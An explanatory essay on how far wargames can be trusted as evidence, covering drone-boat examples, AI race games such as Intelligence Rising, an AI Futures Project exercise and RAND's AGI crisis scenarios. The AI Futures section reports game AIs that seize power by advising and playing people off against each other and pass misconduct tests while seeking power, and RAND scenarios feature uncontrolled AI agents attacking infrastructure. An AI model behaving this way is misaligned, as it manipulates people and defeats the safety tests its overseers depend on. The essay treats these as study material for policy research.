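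Awarding points for winning can distort a game even more. In the missile and factory game, two disarmed players earn 20 units each and two armed players earn nothing, so they have a good reason to disarm together. If the organisers announce that whoever has more points wins, both outcomes become ties, and a player who disarms alone finishes 60 points behind. The players no longer have that reason to cooperate, although the payoff table is the same. Some people will play to win without such an announcement. One of Pilisuk's students, an active campaigner for disarmament, repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense. He said afterwards that he had felt he ought to disarm, but the chance to make a killing was too great.

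These problems make it unwise to take dates or rates from a game about a long competition, but they do less harm to what players learn about trade-offs. Suppose Blue has 100 million a year and spends 80 million of it on ten destroyers, and the drone boats need 30 million a year for five years. Blue will have to lay up two destroyers long before the first boat arrives. That conclusion depends on prices, which accountants can check, rather than on guesses about how fast Red's research will go. Players who had only read the programme's brochure might not have thought about those five years, or about what Red could do in them.

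Games can also reveal possible reactions, such as Red's empty ferries, but not whether a real enemy would take two years or ten to think of them. Players cannot choose a reaction that the rules do not offer, which is a weakness of SAFE's small menu. The designers should let players propose their own reactions and have the control staff set a price and a delay for each. The players can then repeat the game with the boats arriving two years late. If Blue no longer wants the boats, the case for them depends on the shipyard's schedule, and the navy should check how often the shipyard has delivered on time.

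## What do games about a race for advanced AI show?

In Intelligence Rising, four teams develop AI from roughly its present state to systems that could transform the world. Two teams usually play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game lasts four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who helped create the game, told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to make it shorter, "and it just doesn't work". Even the abbreviated version takes about three hours.

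### How Intelligence Rising works

The teams choose their moves in secret and submit them at the same time. They put resources into research, and each can take two policy actions per turn. Before play, the designers fix a technology tree that shows which discoveries a team needs before it can work on the next one. The rules also define winning and losing.

Suppose the American team restricts exports of advanced chips and subsidises its own AI company. The Chinese team, which has seen neither move, orders its company to share research with the army and tries to plant a spy in the American company. The American company publicly promises a year of safety tests but secretly assigns all its researchers to the next step on the game's technology tree.

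The facilitator, who runs the game, then works out what happened. The tree determines whether the American company was ready for its next technology. But no rules can cover every spying operation players might invent, so the facilitator judges whether this one succeeds and what the spy obtains. Each team then hears only what it would plausibly know, and the next turn begins.

Intelligence Rising is therefore a wargame even by the strict definition. It combines fixed rules for research with free adjudication of players' more inventive moves.

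### Forty-three games

In 2024, three people who had designed and facilitated Intelligence Rising reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They drew on their own reflections and on written records of 17 of the games.

Several patterns recurred in games about a race for advanced AI. Companies raced each other to build more powerful AI, governments and companies formed national blocs, and teams spied on one another. Teams also negotiated agreements, but these were fragile, and a side that was falling behind might turn to military action. The players made all these decisions, but the design of the games contributed to each of them.

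| Pattern | What the players chose | What the game supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | How much to invest, and how much risk to accept | Rival companies, a tree that leads to advanced AI, and conditions for winning |
| National blocs form | Whether to work with a government, and on what terms | Two rival states and very few companies |
| Teams spy | Whom to spy on, and when | Secret moves, and a facilitator who decides what spies obtain |
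| Agreements are fragile | Whether to sign, and whether to cheat | Secret moves, which make cheating easier to hide |
| The side falling behind attacks | Whether to use force, and against what | A visible contest between armed states, and a facilitator who decides how well an attack works |

Of the patterns in these games, racing between companies depends most on the design. A team given a research budget, a rival and a chart of technologies leading to advanced AI will probably spend the budget on moving up the chart. Players also can't discover that a branch of research leads nowhere, or that progress takes forty years, unless the designers have made those outcomes possible.

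The fragile agreements are more informative, because players did not have to negotiate at all. As with other claims about behaviour, why the agreements collapsed matters more than how many did. If one collapsed because nobody could check how many chips the other side was running, a government could ask whether its own inspectors would be able to, but a collapse because only twenty minutes of play remained would be weak evidence about treaties.

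The results also depend on who plays. In one game, one person played China, another played the company Tencent, and two shared the role of the United States. China's player began by investing heavily in secret moves, having learned from playing before that secrecy works well in Intelligence Rising. The moves are therefore weak evidence that China would race in secret. ChatGPT also came out halfway through the four years of games, and players who had used it probably arrived with different expectations about AI.

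The designers acknowledge limitations in both the game and their review of it. The biggest problem for counting outcomes is that the review has no written record of 26 of the 43 games. If an agreement collapsed in 10 of the 17 documented games, for example, the total for all 43 could be anything from 10 to 36, or from 23 to 84 per cent. Facilitators can fill the gap from memory, but they are likely to remember a missile strike better than quiet negotiations.

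The reviewers had also refereed the games. A facilitator who believes that stolen software is easy to use will tend to let espionage succeed, and players who see it succeed will try it more often. The facilitator may then sincerely report that espionage was important in most of his games. An outside observer with the facilitators' logs could check whether some facilitators' games had much more espionage than others'.

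### Why "usually" is not a probability

Even a perfect record of all 43 games would only show how often something happened under their rules, with their players and facilitators. To estimate how likely it is in the real world, we would also need to know how likely the world is to resemble the games.

Suppose that the side falling behind attacks in 60 per cent of games in which the first country to build advanced AI gains a permanent advantage. When the rules let rivals catch up within two years, it attacks in only 10 per cent. If the designers always use the first set of rules, their records will show attacks in 60 per cent of games. But if there is only a one in five chance that a lead would be permanent in reality, the estimate falls to 20 per cent:

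P(attack) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

All these figures are invented. Nobody can measure the one in five by playing more games, because it depends on questions about the technology, such as how quickly a rival could copy it, that the designers have to answer before the game starts. The calculation also assumes that real leaders would behave like the players.

### A cautious Washington or a cautious Beijing

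The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a tabletop exercise that can last more than six hours. Players represent governments, AI companies and people who work on AI safety. One player plays the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so the AIs may be loyal, hostile or something in between.

The group's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its writers drafted the story one period at a time, then discarded the result and started again, and they say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. The exercises may well have suggested moves the writers would have missed. But the writers decided what to keep, so the exercises can't be counted as separate confirmations of the story.

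One participant described two games with opposite results. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expected the real government to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

The participant explained that the two governments had very different bargaining positions. The United States had much more computing power, so China expected to lose the race and would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. A cautious China had little to offer an American government that expected to win and did not fear losing control of its AI. China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States, to support its proposal.

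This argument is plausible and suggests that a pause may depend on which country wants it, but the evidence for it is one game of each kind. The China game began about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and he wanted to try again. The whole argument also depends on an American lead in computing power that the organisers built into the game.

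The American-led game resembled *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project has since published in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. A game in which such a pause succeeds can help to show how one might work. It can't show that a government would attempt one, because the American government's willingness was part of the scenario.

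The AIs in the China game gained power partly by advising everyone important and playing people off against each other. The idea that real AI systems could do this is a performance claim. The participant doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the game, where a human player spoke for the AIs.

Other events in the game raised possibilities that researchers can investigate by other means. The companies tested their AIs for flagrant misconduct, and the AIs passed because they had ethical limits, even though they also wanted power. Researchers can check whether real safety tests would miss similar AIs. Missile strikes in the game also destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan makes 3 a month, a month's output adds 3 per cent. If strikes leave only 20 units, the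 same output adds 15 per cent.

Much in the AI Futures exercise depends on quick rulings, as in Intelligence Rising. Another player, who had also played a different 90-minute AI game, thought the shorter game taught about as much. In both games, that player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but the person running the game only had time to improvise quickly.

### RAND's scripted crises

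RAND has held more AI games than either of these groups, but its games are much shorter. Rich Girven reported that his RAND team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. The scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition.

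*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation, and usually play the American president's senior security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what to recommend. In the second turn, the expert returns with an update that the organisers wrote beforehand, usually describing a worse situation.

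Smith and colleagues describe a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Because they learn this regardless of what they recommended in the first turn, and because nobody plays China, by the strict definition the exercise is closer to a structured discussion than a wargame.

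In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to respond assertively and prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If the AI agents were acting alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop the agents spreading. They could not do both, so a mistake about the culprit might cause a confrontation with the country whose help they needed most. This conclusion follows from the options themselves, so it would hold even if the attack in the scenario were far-fetched.

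Racing is part of the script in other RAND scenarios. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs in which American intelligence agencies discover that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. These runs cannot be evidence that China would start such a programme, because the organisers wrote that decision into the scenario.

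These games are better evidence about how Americans might respond. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

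So the same news led some players towards a race and others towards a deal. However, Predd and colleagues did not assign players their beliefs, and people who fear China may favour aggressive policies for other reasons. A researcher could separate the causes by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that a rival could copy AGI within six months, and the rest that it could not.

The players in these exercises are not representative of government. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. All 11 players in one run were officials, while another run had one official and 11 analysts. Comparing these two runs could hint at whether officials respond differently from analysts, although the organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. RAND also looked for people who had worked on AI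 policy or shown an interest in it, so its players may take talk of AGI more seriously than their colleagues do.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. That is useful advice about preparing for such a pandemic, but the organisers wrote the race for weapons into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence that one would happen.

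RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, and the officials lost the influence they had in the first turn. Because the scenario included this release, no country in the game could control AI by regulating its own companies, and an official might reasonably leave convinced that the same is true in reality.

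Girven says the aim of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, an exercise can succeed even if the crisis it depicts never happens.

### Do the games confirm one another?

Players in several of these games wanted better ways to check what others were doing. RAND's players asked for reliable tests of companies' technical claims and for ways to trace an AI attack to its source. Agreements in Intelligence Rising were fragile. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about Chinese AGI in which some participants played China and others played American agencies. Verifying intelligence was an urgent question in that exercise too.

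In each case, though, the organisers had hidden the information. Smith and colleagues did not tell players who had carried out the attack, Intelligence Rising keeps moves secret, and the Institute for Security and Technology deliberately gave its players incomplete information. The wish for verification is believable because real governments would also lack this information. But its appearance in several games is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone denied information will ask for it.

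More than one game also involved military force. Sides that fell behind in Intelligence Rising turned to military action, and missiles hit data centres in the AI Futures game. But most of these games start from similar premises, namely that very powerful AI may arrive soon, that the United States and China are the main rivals, and that being first might matter a great deal. Similar behaviour across the games shows what people tend to do when they accept these premises, but it isn't evidence that the premises are true.

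Great-power rivalry also played a large part in a game about a very different subject. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a wargame about AGI and animal welfare. Great powers' moves and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' efforts to help animals. Great-power rivalry may be that important, or the designers may have absorbed the same ideas about AI as everyone else in the field.

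The games also share people and methods. At least one person played both the AI Futures exercise and another AI game. RAND's American and European exercises use the same format, so neither is an independent check on the other's design. RAND's funders for this work include Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also fund a lot of other research on risks from advanced AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no reason to think they dictated any. But games in a small field with the same funders and players can easily rest on the same assumptions.

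Designers who doubt the premises could provide a more independent check by running a game in which AI improves slowly, or one in which a dozen countries keep pace with the leaders. If agreements still collapsed and the weaker side still attacked, the shared premises would be a less likely explanation for those outcomes.

### When real companies asked to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

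This seems different from the games, in which companies usually race. But a company gives up little by publicly calling for a slowdown, just as the American company gave up little by promising safety tests in the invented turn above. Anthropic did give up something by delaying, though smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

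A company might accept a six-week delay because it hopes its rivals will follow, but a company that is racing might also accept one to protect its secrets or avoid an accident. The delay therefore does little to show which kind of company it is. Amodei also opposes a general pause. He wants legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, so the lasting effect of his proposals depends on politicians as well as companies.

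If the companies kept racing, that would not be strong evidence for Intelligence Rising either. Its designers recorded the pattern before these events, but many people who had never played the game also expected AI companies to race in 2024. Seeing whether an agreement proved fragile would be a harder test, but that requires an actual agreement rather than parallel statements by several executives.

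The calls for a slowdown revealed a legal obstacle that a game could easily omit. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. In a game, two company teams can quickly agree to slow down without considering this legal risk, unless the facilitator raises it.

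## How can an outsider tell whether a game's result deserves trust?

The designers of Intelligence Rising published an account of their game's limitations. Outsiders often get much less, perhaps only a headline that a new weapon won, with no rules, log or list of players. Several organisations have written guidance on judging games. It is mainly for people who run or pay for games, but a journalist or legislator can ask most of the same questions.

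### Four tests for a new weapon

SAS-139, a NATO research group on analytical wargaming, gives four tests for a game about a new capability. Did the players use it? Could the game detect a change? Could the analysts isolate the cause of the change? Do the results relate to real operations?

An outsider can check whether the players used the new weapon, because players who have had no time to learn about it may ignore it. If Blue wins while its forty drone boats sit in harbour, the win is not evidence about the boats.

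A game can also fail to show what a weapon does. If Blue's existing fleet already wins nine games in ten, even excellent boats can hardly improve its record. Or the boats may delay Red's landing by three days, but the results will not show this if the staff record only who won.

The other two tests are internal validity, whether the game isolates the weapon's effect, and external validity, whether that effect would hold outside the game. If Blue gets the boats only after a week of practice without them, nobody can separate the effect of the boats from the effect of the practice. A game with no rules for rough seas might isolate the boats' effect and still exaggerate what they would do in a winter storm.

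These tests work best for claims about performance. For a claim about behaviour, whether the players understood their briefing matters more than whether they used the weapon.

The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, a British military centre that opened in 2024, goes further and grades the evidence from each game. According to the hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, analysts decide what data they need before the designers finish the game. They use the Wargaming Evidence Framework Approach to set the quality, validity and confidence that the sponsor requires, then use it again at the end to rate what the game achieved. The final report must include any necessary caveats, and staff keep first impressions separate from findings that the planned analysis has confirmed. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has a team at the hub, helped to develop the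 framework.

An outsider would still want to know how the staff arrived at each rating, which the hub's booklet does not explain. Sponsors see the preliminary findings within two or three days and give feedback before the final report, so it would help to know what changed after their feedback. BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, proposed the original concept in its bid to supply the hub's core wargaming team. Anyone reading the results of a game about a BAE weapon should know this, though none of these points shows that any of the hub's results are wrong.

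### A catalogue of failures

In a 2003 essay, Robert Rubel described five broad ways people misuse wargames. Stephen Downes-Martin expanded the list, and a group from the Naval War College and CNA eventually settled on 21. But they had compiled it by recalling games that went wrong, so it could easily omit failures none of them had seen. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) therefore divides a game into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and examines each for possible failures.

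A game can fail in its objectives because its design settles the outcome in advance, intentionally or not. A sign of this is that the game stops working when someone plays to win. An outsider can ask whether Red was trying to win and, if not, what would have happened if it had tried.

Models often fail when designers reuse them, for example by moving a crude model of air combat from a game about logistics into a game about air combat. It therefore helps to know what the combat rules were originally for.

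Players can also exploit the game instead of solving the military problem. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer training game, with his ship's radars switched off. He had noticed that the computer shortened its turns from two minutes to 30 seconds when missiles were on their way. When the turns shortened, he switched on his radars and fired. Someone who saw only the score might have credited the result to his ship's defences.

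An outsider is most likely to spot failures of analysis. Control may have "hand-waved" a result without recording it. A hasty first summary may be the only analysis anyone does. Or the staff may just announce that the game "validated the concept", as officials did after Millennium Challenge. Weuve and colleagues call such an announcement a conclusion, and probably a bad one, rather than an analysis.

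Weuve and colleagues' catalogue of what can go wrong in a game defines a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, so a game intended to win support for a doctrine is healthy if people come away supporting it. They recognise that a healthy game can have "noxious side effects", but an outsider who hears that a game succeeded still has to ask what it was for. The catalogue also doesn't estimate how often these problems occur.

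Weuve and colleagues think treating games as scientific evidence is generally unhelpful. They compare good analysis of a game to good history, which explains why people made their decisions and how those decisions led to events. NATO's tests treat a game more like an experiment. Which approach is better depends on the claim. Analysts need a fair comparison to show that the boats raised Blue's chance of winning. But showing that Red delayed its landing because it mistook the boats for minelayers requires reconstructing what Red's players saw and thought.

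### What the auditors found

No single office oversees all of the Pentagon's wargames. GAO's April 2023 review is the broadest outside look at them. It drew on more than 50 organisations and examined who runs the games, how the Pentagon uses them and what it does to ensure their quality.

Officials named ten guides to good wargaming, and GAO found that the guides shared 13 principles covering design, play, documentation and analysis. Wargamers therefore broadly agree on what a good game requires, though this agreement does not show how many games meet the standard.

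GAO also heard about conflicts of interest. Officials at one military command described a game run by an aerospace contractor and wondered whether the company was using it to promote systems it sold. Government staff have a different problem, since a bad result may embarrass their superiors. Some organisations are partly protected from these pressures. The Naval War College's wargamers are outside their sponsors' chain of command, and federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity. But independent organisations can lack information they need. One federally funded centre did not know about some underwater capabilities that were vital to its game, so it could not judge the players' moves properly.

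Even insiders struggled to find out what earlier games had shown. The Pentagon set up a central wargame repository in 2015, but most sponsors did not have to contribute to it. Several officials who worked on wargames had never heard of it, and others wrongly thought it was no longer maintained. An officer who read that a weapon had succeeded in one game might therefore have had no practical way to learn that it had failed in three others.

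GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. The status list that GAO keeps shows three as implemented:

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| Assess the use of internal and outside wargame providers, then deal with any risks (two recommendations) | Open |
| Create a department-wide approach to sharing wargame data | Open |
| Choose an office to keep a master calendar of games, and require organisations to report to it (two) | Open |
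| Evaluate standard training and qualifications for wargamers in the Army and Marine Corps (two) | Open |
| Do the same in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force (three) | Implemented |

The Navy now has qualification requirements for the people who direct, develop and analyse games, and in 2026 the Naval War College developed a two-week introductory course. These steps should improve the games. But as of December 2025, GAO had received no update on any of its seven open recommendations, which include all five about who runs the games and how the Pentagon shares information on them.

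### What kind of game was it?

The RAND game designer Elizabeth Bartels writes in *Adding Shots on Target* (2017) that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform or show in detail what it will cost. In her later doctoral research, she divided policy games into four types according to what their sponsors want to learn.

| Type of game | What it can supply | Example with the drone boats |
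|---|---|---|
| System exploration | A picture of a problem, built from what different experts know | Officials work out whose consent the navy needs to refuel the boats abroad |
| Alternative conditions | Evidence that changing a condition changes decisions | Half the groups have the boats when they receive an ultimatum |
| Innovation | New options, not yet tested | Red's players think of sending empty ferries as decoys |
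| Evaluation | Strengths and weaknesses of an existing option | Red tries to defeat the navy's actual plan for the boats |

Sponsors can easily misreport one type of game as another. Suppose the navy runs an innovation game in which umpires approve almost any imaginative use of the boats, because the aim is to collect ideas. Blue will probably win, but that victory would mean much less than the same victory in an evaluation game, where Red's players look for ways to beat the boats.

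### The cycle of research

Peter Perla argued in *The Art of Wargaming* that games belong in a cycle with mathematical analysis and live exercises, in which each method raises questions for the others. Analysts can calculate what a weapon should do under stated conditions. A game can show how people might use or counter it, and an exercise can show whether real crews and equipment can do what the players assumed.

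Bartels describes a RAND team that had designed a model of how a crisis might spread into space. Before paying to program it, the team ran a short manual game to see whether experts behaved as the model predicted. Players repeatedly escalated because they felt they had to "appear strong", much as expected. But they also took some actions purely to signal their intentions, which the model did not include, so the team decided to add signalling. The signalling is probably better evidence than the escalation, because the researchers had been looking for escalation but had not expected the signals.

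The cycle would be useful for the drone boats too. Suppose Red's players hide 20 transports among 20 empty ferries. If the boats cannot tell them apart, about 20 of the 40 boats will attack ferries. The navy then tests the boats at sea and finds that they recognise and ignore four out of five ferries but never ignore a transport. In effect, the boats now choose among 20 transports and four ferries, so about 33 of the 40 will attack transports. The navy can then use the measured recognition rate in its next game.

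Bartels distinguishes between follow-up work that tests whether a result represents the real world and work that tests whether it extends to other situations. The sea trial is an example of the first, and playing the same invasion on a different coast would be an example of the second. In either case, she advises researchers to change as little as possible between stages and to document what they change. As with the games about AI, agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share an assumption, such as a hit rate from the manufacturer.

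### Does the sponsor need better science?

In 2021 the analysts Yuna Wong and Garrett Heath asked whether the Pentagon's wargaming was good enough. Justin Peachy, a researcher at CNA, replied that this might be the wrong question. He argued that sponsors have hard, poorly defined problems that more layers of quality control would not solve, and that they want recommendations "yesterday" and rarely want a perfect method.

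In Peachy's view, a wargame's usefulness lies in its outputs, not its methods. Peachy describes a military command that renamed a tabletop exercise an "event" because it expected the participants to argue about whether the exercise was really a wargame. Another sponsor had to tell Congress how wargames had affected long-term plans and purchases, and a discussion of each game's methods would only have got in the way.

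A game's method hardly matters when people can easily check the result, as they can with many everyday games. If a rough two-hour game reveals that a plan has no fuel trucks, the commander can count the trucks that afternoon. But nobody can quickly check a claim that drone boats would stop an invasion in 2035. Until a war or a demanding trial tests that claim, outsiders have to judge it mainly by the game's method. A sponsor may also find a result useful because it supports the sponsor's budget, but that gives nobody else a reason to believe it.

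The amount of scrutiny should depend on how people want to use the result. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub has sponsors agree, when they commission a game, on the level of assurance they need. A game that only collects ideas can be quick and informal. If officials later cite that game to justify a purchase, they are relying on assurance that its staff never tried to provide.

### Secrecy and public archives

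Pentagon wargames are usually classified, often for good reason, since publishing a weakness could help an enemy. But organisers can withhold the range of a missile and still disclose how many times they played the game, who paid for it, what sort of people played the enemy, which moves the control team refused and whether that team reversed any results. In 2022 the Marine Corps said it planned to publish unclassified versions of all its service-level game reports within 90 days of each event, according to GAO. Such reports would help, although the Marine Corps would still choose what to leave out.

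Public archives let outsiders check a game much more closely. The Hoover Institution keeps an archive of design materials and data so that other people can evaluate, replicate and test the games. Its *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* stores everything from its own games there, and its *Historical Games & Materials* lists 141 items. An outsider who has the complete rules can recruit new players or halve a weapon's hit rate to see whether the conclusion still holds. A different referee can also judge the moves again if there is a full record of them.

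Another check is to replay a historical battle. Rohrer suggests in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* that students play a simplified version many times and compare the spread of results with what happened. If the side that lost the real battle wins 95 plays out of 100, the rules probably have a serious fault, although the real winner may have been extremely lucky. A good match is less conclusive, because two errors can cancel out. If the rules make guns twice as accurate as they really were and ships twice as tough, the game might still produce the right number of sinkings. The errors would no longer cancel if the game added a new weapon that ignores armour.

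Outsiders cannot learn from an archive what nobody wrote down or how many secret games had the opposite result. The games they can examine most fully are either old ones, about weapons that are no longer new, or ones their designers meant to be public.

### "Drone boats win wargame"

Suppose the navy's programme office issues this invented statement:

> In a wargame this spring, Blue defeated an invasion in five of six runs with our new drone boats, and in only three of six without them. The game validates the boats, proves that we have overtaken our rival, and shows that the boats will deter an attack.

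The statement makes a performance claim, a standing claim and a behaviour claim, all based on a difference of two victories. Blue won five of the six runs with boats and three of the six without. If the boats made no difference, chance would put at least five of the eight wins in the runs with boats about 27 per cent of the time. So even if the navy ran the game perfectly, the score is weak evidence. An outsider can learn more by asking how the staff produced it.

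| What to ask | A reassuring answer | A damaging answer | What the damaging answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the boats do in the five wins? | They sank most of the transports | Submarines won three of the five | Only two of the wins can count for the boats |
| In what order did people play? | A random order, with new players each time | All the runs without boats came first, with the same players | Practice may explain the improvement |
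| Where did the boats' hit rate come from? | Sea trials with decoys and bad weather | The manufacturer's brochure | The result holds only if the brochure is right |
| What could Red do? | Anything its forces allowed | Red could not use decoys | The result holds only against an enemy without decoys |
| Did control reverse any results? | None, and the log is public | It reversed one defeat in the runs with boats | The score becomes four wins against three |
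| Which forces did each side have? | Both had the forces they expect in 2035 | Blue had its 2035 fleet and Red had today's | The claim to have overtaken the rival fails |
| Did Red choose to invade? | Yes, and some Red teams decided not to | The scenario ordered it to | The game is no evidence about deterrence |
| Who ran the game? | A group outside the programme office | The boats' manufacturer | Nothing by itself, but the other answers need checking against the log |

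The reversed defeat weakens the result more than it may seem to, because with four wins against three, a gap at least that large in the boats' favour would appear by luck half the time. The damaging answers also undermine different claims. For example, if Red had today's fleet, the navy has no evidence that it is ahead, but it may still have learned something about how the boats would do against that fleet.

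Even if every answer is reassuring, the score is still only five wins against three. If the boats raised Blue's chance of winning from 50 to 83 per cent, the navy would need at least 30 runs of each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few navies will play 60 large games. Asking the players how the boats won, and then testing the doubtful steps at sea, would be cheaper. If every victory depended on the boats telling transports from ferries at night, the navy could send a few boats out at night to see whether they can.

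The programme office might refuse to answer any of these questions because the game is secret, and an outsider shouldn't assume the worst if it does. But if the office would have issued the same statement after a good game or a bad one, the statement should barely change an outsider's opinion of the boats.
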